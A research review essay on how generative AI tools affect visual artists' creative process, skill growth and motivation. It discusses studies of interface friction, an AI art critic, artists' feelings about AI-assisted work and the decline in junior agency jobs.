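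The paper presents part of the debate as a conversation between a Skeptic and an Enthusiast. The Enthusiast has some good replies, including that older tools also shaped what artists could do, and that prompting offers resistance too, since a picture that comes out wrong forces the user to work out what she wanted. The Skeptic answers that she does this in words, outside the medium of the picture, and may mostly be learning to manage the software. That seems right for a painter who works out ideas by painting, but less convincing for an art director, whose job has always involved describing pictures for other people to make.

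Neither paper reports its own experiment, but Saharan and colleagues cite one by McGuire and others in which people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote something themselves. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers presented the task as creating something together with the AI. If this result holds, part of the problem may come from the role that the software gives people.

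### What happened when people tried it

*Productive vs. Reflective* (Xu, Konnova and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing the two kinds of interface, although it used text rather than pictures. In the study, 47 students did two exercises on a digital whiteboard. They first looked for the root cause of a problem by repeatedly asking why it happens, and proposed a solution. They then compared their solution with competing ones and revised it.

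One group of students worked without AI. In the second group, GPT-4 asked each student a "why" question and used the answer to write the next question. Later, it provided information about competitors when the student asked for it. In the third group, GPT-4 filled in both exercises at once, writing both the questions and the answers, and the students only had to read them and make any changes they wanted.

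| | No AI | Step by step | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of topics in the revised problem | Narrower | Wider | Wider |
| Range of topics in the final solution | Narrower | Narrower | Wider |
| Students' rating of their first solution's creativity | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Thinking and decision-making they reported | More | More | Less |

Students who received everything at once produced the broadest final solutions, which is evidence against the idea that pauses always open up people's thinking. But they were also less confident, and one of them said, "I don't think I did much independent thinking". Nobody outside the experiment judged the quality of the solutions. A solution that covers many topics can be thorough or muddled, and some students in the third group found it hard to come up with one answer to so many causes. The participants weren't professional designers, and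 more than half had never done this kind of exercise.

In an even smaller study, *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), nine design students tried an image generator with three kinds of input: typed text, a sketch, and a sketch with tags. The sketch version didn't let them type, so they had to draw what they meant. The students preferred typing, which the paper calls a paradox because sketching may be better for generating ideas. With nine participants, the study is only weak evidence that the most useful interface can differ from the most popular one.

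A better experiment would give two groups of illustrators the same generator, brief and number of hours, but only one group's interface would ask them to explain their choices. Experienced art directors would judge the results without knowing who used which interface. The hours should be equal because if the illustrators who explained their choices made better covers but took twice as long, the improvement might come from the extra time rather than the questions.

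### An AI critic

*Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that leaves the drawing to the artist. She uploads an unfinished illustration and collects pictures whose style she admires. Artly suggests labels for that style, such as "warm tones", which she can edit. A language model then comments on the anatomy, perspective, composition, rendering and colour of her picture, taking her chosen style into account. If she opens a comment, she gets instructions for fixing the problem and links to lessons by Rajabli, who teaches digital art.

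Thirty-eight digital artists, with an average age of 22, tried Artly for about half an hour on their own pictures. Twenty-five wrote that the feedback was helpful. Twenty said the experience made them reconsider their view of AI, 11 said it didn't address their main worries, such as copyright and lost jobs, and three of these people said both. One participant wanted criticism but knew few people who understood art theory, and another was glad not to feel belittled.

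This is good evidence that some artists will accept an AI critic but very weak evidence that it improves their work. The artists rated its usefulness themselves, and only four people sent in before-and-after pictures. Everyone received AI feedback, so there was no comparison with a teacher, a book or looking at the picture again the next morning. Rajabli also recruited the participants from his own social media followers, who may have been inclined to like his tool.

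The three people who described themselves as professionals got the least out of Artly. One complained that there was no way to know whether the AI understands "what your vision really is". Artly used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026, so a current one might give sharper criticism. But Rajabli and colleagues think better models won't fully solve the problem, because experienced artists often have very specific aims that they can't easily put into words or labels. A human teacher may be able to infer some of those aims by watching them draw.

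About half of the participants had a version that could also generate variations of their picture to use as references, but only eight of those 20 people tried it. These eight opened the overall feedback less often than everyone else, a median of about 1.5 times per picture compared with 2.4. They also tended to feel more creative afterwards, but were slightly less likely to say they had gained new ideas. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, a team that tested its tool only by how creative people felt might have put the generator at the centre of the screen.

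Rajabli and colleagues chose not to use the Creativity Support Index as it stands because the index assumes people use a tool to produce something. Artly doesn't produce the artist's picture, so asking artists to rate whether the result was worth the effort makes little sense. Researchers who rely on the standard questionnaire will find it easier to show the value of a tool that makes pictures than of one that teaches people to make them.

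### Who decides when to pause?

Friction can easily become paternalistic. Demanding reasons implies that the user hasn't thought enough, when she may have spent a week with a sketchbook before opening the program. The questions can also take a lot of time. If it takes 30 seconds to explain each rejection, dismissing 39 of 40 covers takes almost 20 minutes, and by the tenth she will probably be typing "don't like it". Explaining all 270 versions of an agency's banner would take over two hours, and the designer would learn nothing from it and switch to other software.

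A fast interface also reflects its designers' choices, such as showing 40 covers instead of two and making them effortless to reject. The Skeptic in Saharan and colleagues complains that many tools "make fluency the default and reflection the exception". An obvious compromise is to let people turn the questions on and off, so that the same illustrator can resize a poster without interruption and be questioned about her book cover. This respects her judgment, but a freelancer on a deadline may turn the questions off and never turn them back on, even if she would have preferred to spend her career working more slowly.

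People also don't always choose the easiest tool. Nearly nine in ten users of the writing workspace enjoyed it more than the plain chat window, although it gave them more to handle. Koch and colleagues say that designers in their earlier studies often preferred more demanding ways of working when these let them express more. Users seem more willing to put in effort when it gives them control over the result than when the software only uses it to check that they were paying attention. That would favour a generator that responds to a rough sketch over one that makes people fill in a form.

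### A refusal and a residency

Some of the clearest choices about AI tools have come from outside research. In August 2024, Procreate, the company behind a popular iPad drawing app, announced that it would not put generative AI into its products. This is the simplest way to ensure that users do the drawing themselves, and it probably makes good business sense because Procreate's customers buy the app to draw. But a blanket refusal excludes AI that critiques a drawing or works from a sketch, as well as AI that makes a picture in one click.

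In *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, Heer (2026) describes meeting Paul Freeman, a Calgary artist, in August 2026 at the city's Central Library, where he had a ten-week residency. After the library advertised for someone who used AI as a partner in making art, nearly 3,000 people signed a petition to halt the programme, and the mayor called it a "terrible idea". Many objected that AI companies had trained their models on artists' work without permission, or that clients were already using AI instead of hiring people, and a more thoughtful interface doesn't address either complaint.

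Freeman's method goes back to the mid-1990s, when he made collages on a photocopier. He would divide a collage into a grid, enlarge each part and repeat the process until the picture covered a wall, keeping the odd marks the machine introduced. At the library he divided a small image into four and slowly expanded each part with a generator, again keeping the accidents. Heer saw a landscape of giant insects, which was a small piece of one very large work, and thought it clearly came from the same mind as the earlier pictures.

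Freeman made the work with a program that AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, wrote for him during the residency. The program ran on his own computer, worked with Photoshop, and produced many variations of each section for him to choose from and adjust. He had never opened a Terminal window, where programmers type commands, and the AI saved him the months or years it would have taken to learn programming. Judged by the number of finished works, ten weeks with this much help would look very unproductive.

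The residency avoided the problem of what to measure, because Freeman could change the program whenever it did something he didn't like, and nobody else had to find it useful. A software company needs features that suit thousands of customers, so it has to rely on averages, such as time saved or a score out of 100. A single artist's residency can't show that the tools made the picture better.

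## What does AI assistance do to artists' skill and motivation?

Paul Freeman had been enlarging collages for about thirty years before his residency in Calgary, and that practice probably helped him decide which of the AI generator's accidents to keep. A count of finished works leaves out this kind of skill because it doesn't measure how making the work changes the artist. A book cover that taught an illustrator how to light a face counts the same as one that taught her nothing, and the six failed sketches behind it don't count.

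Artistic growth means lasting gains in a maker's skill, judgment and personal style. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains why drafts, failures and revisions may produce much of this growth. Psychologists distinguish performance, or how well people do while they practise, from learning, or what they can still do after a delay and in new conditions. Practice feels harder when people have to recall things, check themselves and correct their own errors, but what they learn often lasts longer. Psychologists call these obstacles desirable difficulties. If AI removes them, a picture may get better while the artist learns less from making it. The young creative in Adobe's survey who wanted to learn through mistakes seems to have suspected this.

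Suppose one illustrator makes 100 covers a year without AI, and her covers get 5% better each year as she learns. Another uses AI to make 150 a year that start out equally good but never improve. If we multiply the number of covers by their quality, the second illustrator's output is 50% higher in the first year, and the first doesn't overtake her until the tenth. If the second's covers also improve, by 2% a year, she stays ahead for about 14 years. If AI helps her learn faster than she would have alone, the first never catches up. These numbers are invented, but a manager who compared the two illustrators' output after one year couldn't tell which case applied.

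### Taking the AI away

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested how creative people were on their own after working with AI, in two experiments with 1,100 people recruited online. In the first, 460 people had two minutes per object to think of creative uses for things such as a tyre or a bottle. For the first three objects, one group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas of their own. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without help.

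On that last object, the ideas of people who had seen strategies were less original than those of people who had worked alone throughout, according to software trained on human ratings. They were also more alike. The people who had seen ready-made ideas showed no clear loss. All three groups came up with similar numbers of ideas, so counting ideas would not have revealed the difference.

In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave some of them its answer. It gave others a list of related words and encouraged them to find the link themselves. On two later puzzles without AI, those given the related words scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had never had help (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Again, those given answers showed no clear loss.

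These results are discouraging for designers who want AI to coach people instead of answering for them. But the coach was a fixed text that couldn't respond, and it took longer to read than an answer, so people may have been tired or overloaded. We also can't infer much about effects over a career from a few minutes with AI and a test one minute later.

Studies of schoolwork have tested people over longer periods, with very different results. Fan describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice maths problems by 48%, but the students then scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. When the tutor gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of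 the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they stopped having access to it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners.

Losing an AI tool can affect persistence as well as accuracy. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answer if they asked. Those who had the AI then lost it without warning, and on three more problems they did worse and were less persistent than those who had worked alone. An artist who gives up sooner when drawing a difficult hand would also get less practice.

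The strongest counter-evidence comes from a writing study, *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), in which people practised cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those with the tool improved more on a writing test a day later, despite having put in less effort. Just seeing an AI-revised example worked as well. Art students have also learned by copying good examples for centuries. But a cover letter has a conventional form that one example can teach, while a personal style is harder to learn from examples available to everyone.

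AI can also judge people's ideas without generating any itself. *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback* (De Chantal, Beaty and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of feedback improved creativity, based on an online experiment with 554 people and a larger study in a natural setting. Whether the benefit lasts after the feedback stops matters for artistic growth.

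Fan thinks the results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but treats this as a strong candidate explanation rather than an established fact. It would explain the maths and writing trials fairly well, but it fits Kumar's experiments less well. In those, the clear losses were among people who got strategies or hints and still had to do the rest of the thinking, not among those who were given ideas or answers.

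### Thirteen painters after five years

No 2026 study seems to follow working artists for months and then test what they can do without AI. *From Style Replication to Style Exploration* (2026) includes a two-week field study of four professional digital artists, who used an experimental tool on their own projects, kept diaries and gave interviews. Two weeks is a short time to develop a style.

*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a long-term study, but it measured attitudes. It surveyed and interviewed Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, starting with 17 and ending with 13. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average attitude to using AI in creative work fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 8.1 in 2024 and slipped to 7.6 in 2025. Their concern that AI would make art more uniform and reduce individual style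 fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024. None of the 12 survey questions covered how well they drew or how much they enjoyed it.

In interviews, one game artist said she used to produce a concept drawing a week, which made her one of the fastest in her company. With AI she makes three a day, but her salary has barely changed. Another painter sketches by hand, lets AI add the colour, and then corrects the picture so that "my work feels meaningful". A third always does some parts herself, such as the character's face. But a hobbyist said, "I have no meaning anymore".

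These painters are clear about which parts of the work they want to keep, but the study can't show whether the one who delegates colouring is losing her sense of colour. The study is also small and contains an inconsistency, since it quotes a painter in 2025 whom its table lists as having left after 2022.

### Boredom on the next task

Artists also need a reason to keep practising. The intrinsic motivation principle of Teresa Amabile, one of the researchers behind the diary study of time pressure, holds that people are most creative when they are motivated mainly by interest, enjoyment and the challenge of the work itself, rather than by outside pressure or rewards. If that is right, a tool that improves an artist's current picture but makes drawing duller could make their later work worse.

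Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and three colleagues looked for such an effect in four experiments with more than 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review of a subordinate (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some people used ChatGPT for the first task, then did the second alone, while others worked alone on both. AI improved the first piece of work. Performance reviews written with it, for instance, were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone.

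According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, which reprints the researchers' summary, people who had used AI reported on average 11% less intrinsic motivation and 20% more boredom when they moved on to a task without it. People who had worked alone throughout stayed about the same. The researchers think AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often what makes it interesting.

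An illustrator who generates backgrounds with AI all morning might therefore find it harder to enjoy sketching in the afternoon. But the effect could be a brief reaction to the contrast between the two tasks, and the experiments can't show that it builds up over months. The tasks in the experiments also included writing performance reviews, which few people love. Someone who loves drawing might be relieved to get back to it, and participants did regain their sense of control when they returned to working alone.

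Other research is mixed. Fan cites an essay-writing trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT made no detectable difference to intrinsic motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes several studies in which AI raised motivation, including one of Iranian students learning English. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a wider review, reports that the effect depends on how much freedom people have in how they use AI and whether they experience it as help or as a threat. AI may therefore affect a novelist who chooses to hand over her proofreading differently from a designer whose manager has tripled her quota.

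*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work between people and AI on a 1,000-word piece of creative writing. In one, the AI led everything from the first ideas to the editing, and people mainly approved or rejected what it produced. These writers were less satisfied, and their work was worse and less varied. They gave up the most interesting part of the job but took about as long as the others.

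### "It contains love"

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked people to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate how they felt about each. They ran the study three times, with 201 Americans, 250 Britons and another 200 Americans, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. The table shows some of the British results, on scales from 1 to 7.

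| Average rating | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Love in the work | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Positive feelings | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |

The love score, which averages three statements including "It contains love", has the largest gap in the table. The motivation score includes the wish "to grow and learn new things", so it partly measures interest in artistic growth. Guilt was low for work made with or without AI, but higher for work made with it.

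In what Carson and colleagues call experiments, people recalled works they had already made instead of making new ones. They chose which works to recall, so someone might compare a quilt she spent all winter making alone with a birthday poem she wrote with AI last week. In the British study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the work they had made alone, and only 25 chose one as the work they had made with AI. The difference in how much people loved the two works was also larger when they described the unaided one first. All the ratings come from the makers themselves, in two countries where many people distrust AI. Most of the works were unpaid, so the results are more relevant to hobbies than to paid work.

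Carson and colleagues found that the differences in intrinsic motivation and quality disappeared when they adjusted for effort, while the differences in love and authenticity remained. They suggest that motivation may depend on effort rather than on AI as such. But most of these tools are meant to save effort, so if people care less about work that took less effort, AI could still reduce their motivation.

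Another result makes it harder to blame AI for the gap in authenticity. People rated how central AI had been to the work, from playing little or no part to creating almost all of it, and this rating correlated only weakly (−0.13) with how authentic they had felt. If AI were causing the gap, works made mostly by AI should feel much less authentic than works where it helped a little. Carson and colleagues conclude that any amount of AI seems to reduce authenticity, but the weak correlation could also mean that people had recalled two different kinds of work.

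In the third study, Carson and colleagues tried to change how much love people saw in their unaided work. They asked some people about the parts they had felt passionate about and others about the parts they hadn't. The two groups averaged 5.97 and 5.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the three studies are good evidence that people feel differently about the AI work they remember, but weak evidence that AI caused the difference or that anyone will draw less because of it.

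### Fewer juniors

Professional artists also need someone to pay them before they become very good. The IPA (2026), which represents British advertising agencies, counted 2,936 employees aged 25 and under at its member agencies in September 2025, down 19.2% from 3,632 a year earlier. The number of older employees fell by only about 5%. The share of agencies with trainees or apprentices dropped from 56% to 43.4%. D&AD's report also warned about the loss of junior roles.

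AI may be part of the explanation. Creative and other non-media agencies lost 14.3% of their staff, while media agencies, which plan and buy advertising space, added 2.4%. But only 8% of all agencies said they had cut staff as a direct result of AI, and 24% expected to do so within a year. Vacancies fell by 40.8% overall, and by 34.7% even at media agencies. LBBOnline reported that the number of young employees was already falling in the previous year's census.

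Weak hiring for any reason could produce a fall of 19.2%, because people leave this age group as they get older. If ages were spread evenly from 21 to 25, a fifth of the group would turn 26 each year, so a complete hiring freeze would shrink it by 20% even if nobody resigned. Agencies did hire some young people, but they also lost some to other jobs. AI may be one reason for the weak hiring, as some agencies in Productive's survey reported, but the census doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI rather than to a shortage of clients or money.

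Whatever the cause, fewer people are getting this training. Even routine work such as cropping banners may teach a beginner something about composition, but her employer has limited reason to pay for that learning. Staff turnover at IPA agencies was 24.8%, which would mean an average stay of about four years if that rate continued. In the example of the two illustrators, the one who was learning didn't catch up until the tenth year, when she would probably be working for someone else.

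### Newcomers, veterans and directing AI

A person who would never have drawn anything without AI has no drawing practice to lose. There is good evidence from the markets for stock images and ebooks that AI brings in such people, or at least more sellers. A grandmother who uses AI to illustrate a story for her grandchildren has gained something even if she never learns to draw. But nobody seems to have followed these newcomers to see whether they develop as artists. Rajabli and colleagues acknowledge that AI has made images easier to produce, but argue that most of the tools focus on efficiency and do little for artistic growth.

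There is little evidence that experienced artists lose less than beginners when they use AI, and some evidence points the other way. Carson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He in which experts who used AI lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices did, probably because it took over the skills they identified with. That study concerns feelings rather than ability, but Fan describes professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI and scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without. Experience may protect the skills people already have but not the ones they are still learning, such as animation for a painter of twenty years.

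Directing AI is also a skill, and some experimental evidence supports this. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) describes research in which people working with AI did not automatically become more creative, even after many rounds, but did improve over time when they had instructions on how to develop ideas together with it. An illustrator who uses AI only to finish more covers may therefore not get much better at directing it.
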